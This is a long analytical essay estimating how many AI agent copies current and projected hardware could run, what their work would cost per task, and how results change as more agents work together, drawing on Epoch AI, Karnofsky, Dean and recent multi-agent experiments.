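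The advantage of thinking faster shrinks when the tool is slow. Suppose a programmer spends 50 minutes thinking and 10 minutes waiting for tests to run. An AI copy that thinks ten times as fast finishes in 15 minutes, a quarter of the time. If the programmer thinks for 10 minutes and the tests take 50, the copy still needs 51 minutes. Its owner can run a hundred such jobs side by side, but must pay for a hundred sets of tests.

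Laboratory equipment is harder to multiply than software, and a physical experiment takes an AI copy as long as it takes a chemist. People also have an advantage for now in anything that requires a legal identity, such as bank accounts and contracts. An agent that needs a signature has to ask a person and wait for the response.

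## How many copies could be run?

The number of copies a company can run depends on how fast its computers are and how much computation each copy takes:

copies = available computation per second ÷ computation per second for one copy

Nvidia's H100, the AI chip that researchers use as a yardstick, can perform about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. Suppose a model needs 300 billion operations to produce a token, and each copy writes 10 tokens a second. Each copy then needs 3 × 10¹² operations a second, so one chip could in theory run about 330 copies. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. If only a tenth of the chip's capacity is used for arithmetic, it can run about 33 copies.

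A single chip often can't hold a large model's weights, so a company spreads one set over a group of chips, and many copies share that set. A running instance can therefore need a few dozen GPUs, according to Epoch, even though each GPU provides enough computation for dozens of copies.

### What the training hardware could run

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky estimated that whoever created the first human-level AI system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He took his inputs from the "biological anchors" report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computation such a system would need, partly by comparison with the human brain:

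- Training the system takes 10³⁰ operations.
- Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second.

Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years, so his arithmetic is right. But this is the total amount of work, and the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took 100 days, the same machines could run about 1.2 billion copies at once and finish the 317 million years of work in another 100 days.

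Karnofsky was imagining 2036, and his training run is so large that all the AI chips running in the world at the end of 2025 would have needed about five years to complete it, if 40% of their capacity went into useful arithmetic. He also assumes that running each copy takes only a tenth of the computation in the central estimate of Cotra's report. With the central estimate and the same training run, the result would be 32 million years of work. However, Karnofsky points out that using all of the report's central assumptions would give more copies than his own, because they also include far more computation for training.

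Today's language models give a very different answer. To produce a token, a computer performs about two operations for each weight in the model, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, because the computer also has to work out how to change the weights. For a model with *N* weights and *D* tokens of training text, this means

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

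compute to run the model for one token ≈ 2 × *N*

tokens that the training compute could process ≈ 3 × *D*

The size of the model cancels out, so only the amount of training text matters. If *D* is 30 trillion tokens, the amount of computation used to train the model could process 90 trillion tokens when running it. Suppose a digital worker processes 10 tokens a second for 2,000 hours a year, or 72 million tokens a year. The training compute is then enough for 1.25 million years of work.

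Karnofsky's answer is about 250 times as large. His copies also work day and night, about 4.4 times as many hours as the worker in the second calculation, so adjusting for hours widens the gap to a factor of about 1,100.

This gap comes from the amount of training. At 10 tokens a second, Karnofsky's copy would use 10¹³ operations per token, the same as a language model with 5 trillion weights. Using 10³⁰ operations to train that model would take 33 quadrillion tokens, about 1,100 times 30 trillion. Karnofsky's system therefore needs far more computation to train, relative to what it needs to run, than a language model does. If developers reach human-level AI with much less training than he assumed, they will probably reach it sooner, but the training hardware will run fewer copies.

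The second answer also depends on how long training took and how efficiently the chips run the model. If training took 100 days, the same machines could do 3.65 times as much work over a full year, enough for about 4.6 million workers. But chips usually do less useful arithmetic when they run a model than when they train one. If the share of their capacity put to useful work fell from 40% to 10%, the number would drop to about 1.1 million.

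### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

A company also has chips that it didn't use for its latest training run. In October 2025, Epoch AI therefore estimated how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy, based on the company's hardware and its users. A *digital worker* is the amount of AI output that matches one person's output on tasks that AI can already do.

Epoch first estimated how many tokens OpenAI's model GPT-5 could produce in a day, in two ways:

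1. **From the hardware.** OpenAI had chips equal to about 1.1 million H100s, and used about 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models. Epoch reckoned that these could perform about 10²⁵ useful operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.
2. **From the users.** ChatGPT probably handled about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus a quarter more for businesses that connect their own software to the model, this comes to about 20 trillion tokens a day.

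Epoch's median estimate was 19 trillion tokens a day. This is plausible, since Google's models reportedly processed about 35 trillion a day.

The harder step was deciding how many tokens equal a day of human work, which Epoch estimated in two ways. The first was based on the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute. For the second, Epoch counted the tokens GPT-5 needed to do software tasks that take a person an hour. The tasks came from METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do.

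| Basis for the conversion | Tokens per eight-hour day | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | about 80 million |
| GPT-5's token use on software tasks | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |

Epoch's combined central estimate is 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Epoch calls the calculation speculative.

The conversion from software tasks is more informative because it starts from finished work. The other conversion assumes that a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought, which needn't be true. Still, software may not be typical. Epoch mentions that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest, so doing a translator's daily work might take many fewer tokens than doing a programmer's.

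Seven million is more than three times the workforce of the world's largest employer, which has 2.1 million staff. This doesn't mean that OpenAI could do the jobs of 7 million people, since most jobs include tasks that current systems can't do at any price. Much of the 19 trillion tokens also already goes to ChatGPT users, and OpenAI would have to turn them away to put all its digital workers on other jobs.

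The "tens of millions of workers" Epoch also mentions are people whose jobs might be affected if AI could do a good part of their work much more cheaply, not additional digital workers.

Other researchers base their estimates on the brain's computing power. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same OpenAI hardware could match only about 100,000 brains. Epoch describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, although 7 million is only about 70 times 100,000. Nobody knows the brain's computing power precisely, and a language model may need much more or much less computing power than a brain to do the same job. The token method at least uses measurements of the AI systems that would do the work.

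### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

A company can use the same chips to run many copies slowly or a few quickly. To produce the next token, a chip has to read the model's weights from its memory. It can use that one read to produce a token for each of many copies at once. But the chip also has to read every copy's working memory, and each copy's next token takes longer as the batch grows.

In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) worked out both extremes for a model with 10 trillion weights. The study supplements *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop over the following years. Dean assumed 1,000 specialised chips of the kind he expected an AI company to have in 2027, each with the computing power of 100 H100s and 200 times an H100's memory speed.

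| | Many slow copies | Few fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per second, each | 45 | 1,350 |
| Tokens per second, in total | about 20 million | about 1.4 million |

The fast copies think 30 times as quickly as the slow ones, but together they produce only about a fifteenth as many tokens. The speed is worth the lost output when a job consists of steps that have to be done in order. The owner would do better with slow copies for a job like a million separate sets of accounts, which can be done in parallel.

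Dean expected the leading AI company to settle somewhere in between. He forecast that by the end of 2027 it could run about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its computing power, which would equal the thinking output of 50 million people. His detailed table for the last quarter of 2027 gives lower figures, with 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. By the same measure of human speed, that would equal about 19 million people.

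Dean kept the share at 6% because he thought the company would run short of computing power for experiments before it ran short of AI researchers. He also assumed that AI researchers would make the model more efficient, cutting it from 10 trillion weights at the start of the year to 2 trillion at the end. Without that improvement, the same chips would run fewer copies or slower ones.

Dean's forecast dates from April 2025, so part of it can already be checked. He expected the world to have AI chips equivalent to 18 million H100s by the end of 2025, which is close to later figures. The rest of the forecast depends on AI progress being as rapid as in the scenario, and he describes those later sections as much more conditional.

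### How much computing power the world has

Researchers add up different AI chips by converting them into *H100-equivalents*. A chip that can perform 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. The conversion uses the chips' specifications, so real performance may differ, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The conversion also ignores memory speed, which often matters more for running copies.

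*Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, January 2026) reported that global AI compute had passed 15 million H100-equivalents. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, May 2026) estimated that the chips sold by the end of 2025 amounted to about 20 million H100-equivalents. Not all of them were running by then, because data centres need time to install them. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were in use, and if it takes six, about 12 million.

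OpenAI had about 1.7 million of these, or 10 to 15% of the running total. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), five leading developers had the following at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
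| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Together they had about 6.1 million chips, well under half of those in use. The rest ran smaller developers' models, social media recommendation systems, and other kinds of AI.

OpenAI's total grew about 17-fold in two years, or roughly fourfold a year. The world's stock grew more slowly, about threefold in 2025. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a similar rate of 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1.

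OpenAI's computing power can't grow faster than the world's total for long. Epoch gives an example in which the two largest developers start with 20% of all AI computing power and quadruple their supply each year while the total triples. They would hold about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as factories and power companies could expand the total supply.

Several things could slow that supply:

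- **Chips.** Dean expected chip makers to have enough silicon until 2027, but thought they would be short of advanced packaging, the process that connects a processor closely to its memory. After 2027, he expected silicon production to slow the growth in the number of chips from 1.65 times a year to about 1.25.
- **Memory.** Running copies takes a great deal of fast memory. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts memory at nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components.
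- **Power.** OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Dean forecast that AI data centres worldwide would need about 62 gigawatts by the end of 2027.
- **Money.** Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. If the leading developers already used most of the world's supply, keeping up fourfold growth would mean more than doubling this spending every year.

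Computing power could run short before any of these limits stops growth entirely. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. In a shortage, a company that wanted to run millions of copies for its own research would have to take chips from paying customers.

### How much of it actually runs copies

Developers need much of their computing power for other purposes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its supply roughly evenly in 2025 between serving users and research (including training). Half of its supply at the end of the year was about 870,000 H100-equivalents. If each supported as many digital workers as in Epoch's October 2025 estimate, OpenAI could have deployed about 13 million, almost twice as many as a few months earlier.

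Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion of the agents' decisions that month. That is about one decision every 80 seconds for each running agent.

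Thirty thousand agents is far below estimates in the millions, but a shortage of chips is unlikely to be the reason. Even if each agent had used a full H100-equivalent, together they would have used less than 3% of the H100-equivalents Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The count covers only one platform and excludes customers' agents. It reflects how many agents Anthropic chose to use there, with people still supervising the work, rather than how many it could have run.

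An agent also isn't equivalent to one digital worker, because it might do a person's day of work in an hour or spend most of that hour waiting for a test to finish.

### Comparison with the world's workers

In the blog post *Compute as People*, caseymilkweed compared AI computing power with the world's knowledge workers, giving their number as roughly 1 billion without citing a source. From the prices AI companies charge, the blogger estimated that an H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour, on tasks that models already do. At that rate, Nvidia's chips at the end of 2024, equivalent to about 4 million H100s, could do the work of 8 million people, or about 1% of knowledge workers.

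That comparison understates the chips' capacity, because they run 24 hours a day and people work about eight. With this adjustment, each H100-equivalent supports about six digital workers, so 4 million H100-equivalents support about 24 million. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI is about 15 workers per H100-equivalent, which is fairly close given how rough both calculations are.

The table below applies Epoch's figure of about 15 to larger supplies of chips and shows what happens if each digital worker needs ten times as much computation. The last two rows assume the world's supply keeps tripling each year.

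| Chips that run copies | H100-equivalents | Digital workers | If each needs ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, autumn 2025 | 480,000 | 7 million | 700,000 |
| Half of OpenAI's, end of 2025 | 870,000 | 13 million | 1.3 million |
| All in use, end of 2025 | 16 million | 230 million | 23 million |
| All in use, end of 2026 | 48 million | 700 million | 70 million |
| All in use, end of 2027 | 144 million | 2.1 billion | 210 million |

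On the central estimate, even if every AI chip in the world had run copies at the end of 2025, there would have been fewer digital workers than human knowledge workers. After two more years of growth, digital workers would far outnumber knowledge workers, but not the roughly 5 billion people of working age. These are central figures, and the ends of Epoch's range imply that the chips in use at the end of 2025 could support anywhere from 13 million to 10 billion digital workers.

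A tenfold rise in the computation per worker is quite possible. The number of tokens GPT-5 needed for an hour's work on METR's tasks varied about tenfold. Agents may also have to read far more than they write. In a study that caseymilkweed quotes, agents doing AI research read about 29 million tokens in an eight-hour run and wrote 500,000. Much of what they read was probably repeated text, so a company can save computation by storing the results of earlier readings. Long tasks still take a lot of memory, however.

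If the supply of chips keeps tripling each year, it will make up for a tenfold rise in about two years, so the mistake would delay a large population of copies rather than prevent it. Better software could also lower the cost of running each copy. caseymilkweed expected the cost of running AI to keep falling at least tenfold a year, leaving enough computing power for 10% of knowledge work in 2026 and all of it in 2027. But that forecast is based on the falling price of GPT-4-level output. A company that always uses the most capable model will save less, because newer models may be larger or generate longer reasoning.

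The number of copies needed depends on the claim they are meant to support. It would take 300,000 expert-level copies to do in one year what Genewein and colleagues' group of experts does in ten. Epoch's low estimate of how many copies OpenAI could run is 400,000, so one company may already have enough chips, although its models are not yet expert at everything. If each copy needed ten times the compute, the low estimate would fall short, but the central one would still be more than enough.

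Amodei's country of geniuses would be much larger, doing the work of 500 million people. On the central estimate, it would need more than twice as many digital workers as all the AI chips in use at the end of 2025 could support. Outproducing humanity would take even more workers, and the number would rise further if a million copies working together achieve less than a million people do.

Populations of that size would need a lot of electricity. Dividing OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts by its number of chips, and then by the 15 digital workers each chip supports, gives about 75 watts per worker. A billion digital workers would need about 75 gigawatts. If each needed ten times the compute, they would need 750 gigawatts, more than half of US generating capacity, which Dean put at 1,280 gigawatts in 2025. More efficient chips would reduce this, but he expected the power needed per H100-equivalent to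 fall by only about a quarter between 2025 and 2027.

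## What does their work cost?

A company with enough chips for millions of copies still has to pay to run them, and customers will use the copies only if the work costs less than a person would charge. Three prices matter here, and they haven't moved together:

- The price of a token is what a customer pays for a given amount of text, useful or not.
- The price of a finished task also depends on how many tokens an agent uses and how often it succeeds.
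- The price of a task at the edge of what AI can do is what it costs to have one of the best models, often thinking at length, do something that cheaper models can't.

### From the price of a token to the price of a task

AI companies set their prices per million tokens. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026), which itemises the AI work that went into it, gives the list prices of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol as $2.00 for new text the model reads and $10.00 for text it writes. *Cached input*, which is text the model has already processed and whose results the company has stored, costs $0.20. Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much as GPT-6 Sol, at $4 for reading and $20 for writing, according to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*.

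An agent's total token count is a poor guide to its cost. The agent rereads its working memory at every step, so most of its tokens are cached input, which is cheap. In the programming tasks in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), cached input made up about 90% of an agent's tokens at the lowest thinking effort but only about a quarter of the bill. The agent's output made up less than 4% of the tokens but more than half of the bill.

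An agent may also need several attempts. If each attempt has the same chance of success, the average number of attempts per success is 1 divided by that chance, and someone has to check every attempt. So

cost per success = (tokens per attempt × price per token + cost of checking an attempt) ÷ success rate

*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) provides figures for an example. Its agent system, SPELL, attempted 80 tasks from the programming test Terminal-Bench and solved 36, or 45%, using the model GPT-5.4. On average, an attempt took 20,000 tokens of new input, 49,000 of cached input and 17,000 of output. At GPT-6 Sol's prices, this comes to

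$0.04 + $0.01 + $0.17 = $0.22 per attempt

Suppose the newer model used as many tokens and succeeded as often. If automatic tests checked the work for free, each solved task would cost $0.22 ÷ 0.45, or about $0.49. Epoch AI puts a software engineer's pay at $50 to $100 an hour. At $75 an hour, the agent's solution would cost as much as about 24 seconds of an engineer's time.

Now suppose the engineer has to spend five minutes checking each attempt. That adds $6.25 per attempt and raises the cost per success to ($0.22 + $6.25) ÷ 0.45, or about $14.40. The agent is then worth using only for tasks that would take her more than about 12 minutes. Halving the price of tokens would save only 24 cents per solved task. A higher success rate would save much more. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that agents fail roughly one in three attempts on structured benchmarks. If the engineer's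 agent failed that often, each success would cost about $9.70.

The formula also assumes that each new attempt at a task is as likely to succeed as the last. But the agent might solve the same 36 tasks every time and never the other 44. If each task takes the engineer an hour, and she does those 44 herself, the whole set costs about $3,800 instead of $6,000. She saves 36%, compared with about 80% under the formula.

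When checking is expensive, spending more tokens on each attempt can lower the total cost. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, an agent working from the original bug report solved one programming task 47% of the time at low thinking effort and 99% of the time at high effort. A more structured description of the task also raised the rate, to above 99%. Either change would roughly halve the number of attempts a person had to check.

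### What a team of agents adds to the bill

A team of agents often uses more tokens than a single agent on the same job, as in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, because each member has to read the task background and then whatever the others write.

The extra cost can grow much faster than the team. Suppose each agent writes a report of 1,000 tokens and every other agent reads it. Ten agents read 90,000 tokens in total, which costs 18 cents at GPT-6 Sol's price for new text. A thousand agents read 999 million, which costs about $2,000. The cost per agent rises from about 2 cents to $2, and it recurs with every round of reports. A team can avoid this by having each agent read only a few of the reports, but then an agent might miss something important.

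Whether a team is worth its tokens again depends on the cost of checking its work. If checking is free, a team that uses four times as many tokens as SPELL did would have to succeed four times as often to match the single agent's cost per success. That is impossible, because four times 45% is more than 100%. If the engineer checks every attempt, the team only has to succeed 50% of the time. A customer in a hurry may also pay more for a team that finishes sooner.

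### Why estimates of the price trend disagree

Companies tend to launch a new model at about the price of the models it surpasses, so the price of a given ability falls even though the price of any particular model hardly changes. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured both between January 2025 and July 2026. Models that stayed on sale became only 7% cheaper per token each year. Adjusted for the models' capability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). All of that decline came from better models going on sale, and the adjusted price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

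Other researchers track the cheapest way to reach a fixed level of performance, and by this measure prices have fallen much faster. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites an even larger drop for GPT-3.5-level models, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024.

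The price of a token can rise while the price of a task falls. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* gives an example from FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems. To get about 27% of the problems right, a model from April 2025 had to write 43 million tokens, while one from December 2025 needed only 5 million. The number of tokens fell to less than an eighth but the total cost fell only to about a third, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much.

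In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) allowed for this by multiplying the number of tokens that models used on a test by the prices at the time. They found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year between April 2024 and November 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it fell by a factor of 13 each year, using five tests of mathematics, science and games. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an OpenAI model released in January 2025 cost about $0.30 per question on the science test GPQA Diamond, and less than 18 months later another model reached the same score for $0.0004 per question.

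Epoch's method assumes that customers always switch to the cheapest model that is good enough, which real customers don't do. Developers may also train their models for well-known tests, so the cost of reaching a given score could fall faster than the cost of useful work.

There is little data on the price of a completed task. In one version of Zhu's calculation, the price rose by 36% a year from April 2025. In another, it more than doubled each year from September 2025, and in a third, it fell by 38% a year from March 2026. All of these results are statistically compatible with no change. Zhu had only one round of measurements of tokens per task, from summer 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result in the paper's first version.

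Genewein and colleagues estimate the cost of the computation rather than the price a customer pays. They multiply yearly improvements of 1.5 times in hardware and 3 times in software, and round the result down to 4. If that rate continued, computing that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They imagine that almost anyone could then afford a run like the one behind the Navier–Stokes proof.

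| Source | What is measured | Yearly change |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Lowest cost of reaching a given test score | 13 times cheaper |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of reaching a given test score | 5–10 times cheaper |
| Genewein and colleagues | Cost of computation for a given job (projection) | at least 4 times cheaper |
| Zhu | List price per token, adjusted for capability | 1.7 times cheaper |
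| Zhu | Price per completed task | direction unknown |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running the newest models on a test | 3–18 times dearer |

Most of these figures can be true together because they measure different things. For a company that runs its own copies, the cost of computation matters most, and the fourfold fall is a cautious estimate of how much it has dropped. A customer who needs a particular job done is more concerned with the cost of a given result, which has probably fallen severalfold each year, though the evidence comes mainly from tests with clear answers.

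### How long a new ability stays expensive

Running the newest models has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues report that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at high effort on the puzzle test ARC-AGI. They also found that about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond came with higher spending per question.

gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarizes the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that inference costs will be a lasting burden. Unlike training costs, they recur with every use, so if harder problems need more thinking, each solution will stay expensive. Epoch replies that the cost of solving any particular problem soon falls.

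In a different reply, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that models now cost more per task because they complete longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them. On tasks so long that a leading model completes only half of them, the model costs roughly 3% as much as human labour, and this share has not risen as models have improved. If the 3% is the cost of one attempt, each success costs about 6% as much as human labour, plus the cost of checking. That leaves a wide margin below the cost of human labour, at least for the kinds of task in the data.

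AI systems may still cost more than people at first for some new kinds of work. Suppose an AI system can do a new kind of job for $1,000, and a person does it for $75. If the system's cost falls tenfold each year, it becomes cheaper than the person after about 13 months. This takes nearly two years if the cost falls fourfold each year, and about five years at Zhu's rate. A company with $1 million could pay for 1,000 of these AI jobs at the start. Two years later, it could pay for 100,000 at the tenfold rate, 16,000 at the fourfold rate, or 2,800 at Zhu's rate.

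The wait may be shorter than these averages suggest. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites Epoch's study, which found that the cost of a new level of performance falls by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter after two years. One possible reason is that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until rivals catch up.

If the first human-level system is this expensive, its owner may be able to afford only a few copies, even with enough chips to run many more if each needed less computing. There would be many copies once each became cheaper to run. Some work, though, needs more than last year's abilities. Genewein and colleagues mention cyber-defence, where attackers and defenders both have reason to use the strongest models and to run more of them as prices fall.

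### What happens when everyone wants the same chips

All these trends come from a period when AI systems could do only part of most jobs. If copies could do most jobs completely, many more customers would want them, and the price would depend on the value of the work as well as the cost of running a copy.

Epoch estimates that there are about 15 digital workers per H100-equivalent. If each worked 2,000 hours a year on jobs worth $50 an hour, one chip would produce $1.5 million of work a year. An AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*, so it would earn back its price within weeks, leaving aside power and buildings. If each worker needed ten times as much computation, the chip would still earn back its price in less than a year.

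Customers would therefore bid against one another for computing power. It would go to the most valuable work first, and its price would settle near the value of the least valuable job that still received any. A law firm could outbid the baker, who might have to pay nearly a bookkeeper's wage for a copy to keep the books, even if the copy cost its owner very little to run.

Prices like these would determine who got to use the copies, but they would not reduce the number at work, since every chip would be in use. Premise 4 would still hold for the company that owned the chips, but its customers might save little by replacing people.

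This hasn't happened yet. Epoch reported in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, but PYMNTS found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen their token prices within six weeks that summer. One likely reason is that current models can't replace most workers. When Epoch tried six models on its own staff's work in November, none met its standard for an employee.

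High prices would also pay for more hardware. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch's study of the company suggests that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of computing power.

Building data centres takes longer than raising the money for them. In posts reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch predicts that no data centre will be much larger than Colossus 2, currently the largest, until the second half of 2027. Companies can add chips at other sites in the meantime. The chip maker Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second.

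Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The capacity to run agents also depends on memory and on communication between chips. If human-level AI suddenly increased demand tenfold, capacity would take about 18 months to catch up at the faster rate and nearly two and a half years at the slower one. It would take longer if demand kept rising as the copies became cheaper.

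## How much do results improve as agents are added?

In most experiments, larger groups of agents do better than smaller ones, but each added agent helps less than the one before. How quickly the gains shrink depends on what the experimenters measured, and a group can far outperform a single agent on one measure while only matching it on another.

### Three questions about a group

Someone who asks whether more agents help could mean three things, and each needs its own comparison:

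- Does the group finish sooner? The experimenter gives one agent and a group the same job, and compares how long they take to reach the same result.
- Does the group score higher in a fixed time? The experimenter stops both at the same deadline and compares what they have done.
- Can the group solve something that one agent never could? The experimenter lets single agents use at least as much computation in total as the group, in one long run or many separate attempts, and sees whether any of them succeeds.

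Suppose a chain of 50 bakeries needs its accounts done, and an agent takes an hour per shop. Ten agents would finish in five hours, while a single agent would do only five shops in that time. The group works ten times as fast, so it gets ten times as much done by a five-hour deadline. But the single agent would finish the other 45 shops within two more days, so the group can't do anything here that one agent couldn't do with more time.

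A fixed deadline favours the group because it gives the group more computation. In six hours, 128 agents do 768 agent-hours of work, which would take one agent 32 days. Comparing equal agent-hours is fairer, but agents in a group also use tokens to read one another's messages, so the amounts of computation may still differ.

### How much sooner a group finishes

*RoboTeam* (2026) shows that the measured benefit of adding agents can depend on the deadline. In this test, AI agents control many robot arms at once. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol attempted the tasks alone and in three kinds of multi-agent system. Within six hours per task, the multi-agent systems completed 22 or 23 tasks, about 60% more than the single agent's 14. Given more time, all four arrangements completed about the same number, between 27 and 29.

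On tasks that both completed, the groups were typically 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast as the single agent. With the largest teams of robots, the median task took the single agent 22 hours and one of the groups 5.5 hours. The extra speed required more tokens. A system whose agents always worked in a hierarchy was 1.3 times as fast as one that brought in helpers only when there was work to share, but it used 1.9 times as many tokens.

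OpenAI advertises the multi-agent setting of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, as a way to finish complex tasks faster, though it also calls this its highest-capability setting.

A group isn't always faster, though. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), an agent that could call on four or five workers scored higher than a single agent on ProgramBench, the program-rebuilding test described earlier, but took longer and cost more. The teams made between 44 and 140 tool calls per task, compared with about 20 for the single agent, so part of their advantage may come from doing more work.

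Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 also distinguishes speed from final quality. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, going from one agent to ten improved results the most, and larger groups added much less. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30. Given more time, the groups of 10 and 30 caught up, so the extra agents had mostly made the work finish sooner. The comparison was between groups, so it doesn't show whether one agent would also have caught up.

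### Scores at a fixed deadline

*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest controlled comparison of group sizes so far. The Microsoft researchers built a system in which up to 1,024 agents work on one project without a manager. The agents choose their own parts of the job, share their code and notes, and message one another.

The researchers tested the agents on the five hardest tasks in ProgramBench. One was to rebuild pandoc, a program that converts documents from one format to another. The agents could run the original program but could not read its code or use the internet. They had six hours, after which hidden tests compared their version with the original. Every agent used GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows the share of tests passed and the gain per doubling of the group since the previous size tested.

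| Agents | Five tasks, mean | Points per doubling | Pandoc alone | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.31% | – | 33.89% | – |
| 8 | 20.68% | 0.5 | – | – |
| 32 | 26.52% | 2.9 | – | – |
| 128 | 28.78% | 1.1 | 50.94% | 2.4 |
| 1,024 | – | – | 55.06% | 1.4 |

Going from one agent to 128 takes seven doublings, and each added an average of 1.35 percentage points across the five tasks. The biggest gains came between 8 and 32 agents. Zhan and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs, so it is unclear whether groups of that size are a good choice or the runs just went well. On pandoc, the first seven doublings added 2.4 points each and the last three added 1.4.

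The researchers launched one agent every 30 seconds during the first hour and one every 3 seconds after that, so the group of 128 worked for about 700 agent-hours and the group of 1,024 for about 4,800. The last 4.12 points on pandoc took roughly 4,100 extra agent-hours. The paper gives no token totals, so the cost in money is unknown.

The single agent may also have been a weak baseline. Single agents rarely kept working for the full six hours, so the researchers had to prompt theirs to look for more work whenever it stopped. An agent that runs out of ideas after two hours makes poor use of the other four, which would make any group look better by comparison.

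Agensh shows larger gains in speed. On pandoc, the group of 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the 30-minute check, the group of 32 by the 60-minute check, and the group of 8 by the 90-minute check. The single agent was still below 30% after two hours and ended at 34%, so the group of 128 nearly matched its final score in less than a quarter of the time.

Even very small groups can improve results. *AgentFugue* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents the same question and connected them through a shared store of notes. As the agents worked, a separate model summarized what each had found, tried or ruled out. The other agent could read the summaries and ask for details.

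On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered 36% of questions correctly alone. Two agents got 44.5% under an ordinary planner, which divided the search and merged the results, and 50% with the shared notes. On Humanity's Last Exam, the single agent scored 34%, the pair with the planner 32.2%, and the pair with shared notes 41%. Both kinds of pair had the same tools and the same budget for each agent, so the extra agent alone cannot explain why the pairs with shared notes did better. But some of the gain may come from the model that ran the notes, which Hu and colleagues had trained for that purpose.

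In tests with teams of three, five and eight agents, the larger teams consulted their shared notes more, and each agent spent less effort on its own searches. That may be one reason why further agents add less, since an agent that reads what seven others have found has less time to find anything new.

### Arranging the same agents differently

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested what happens when the amount of work stays the same. They took 100 agents that each worked for 12 hours, and compared three arrangements:

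- 100 agents worked separately.
- Ten teams of ten worked separately, and the members of each team shared a forum.
- All 100 agents formed one team with one forum.

In each case, an automatic scorer picked the best result. Most agents used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model with 27 billion weights. The 12 tasks included speeding up code for AI chips, designing a structure and writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

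Ten teams of ten agents did better than 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and 27% better on average. On a difficult proof task, the best separate agent scored 19 out of 100, and the best team scored 54.8. The teams had no extra agents or hours, so the improvement came from working together.

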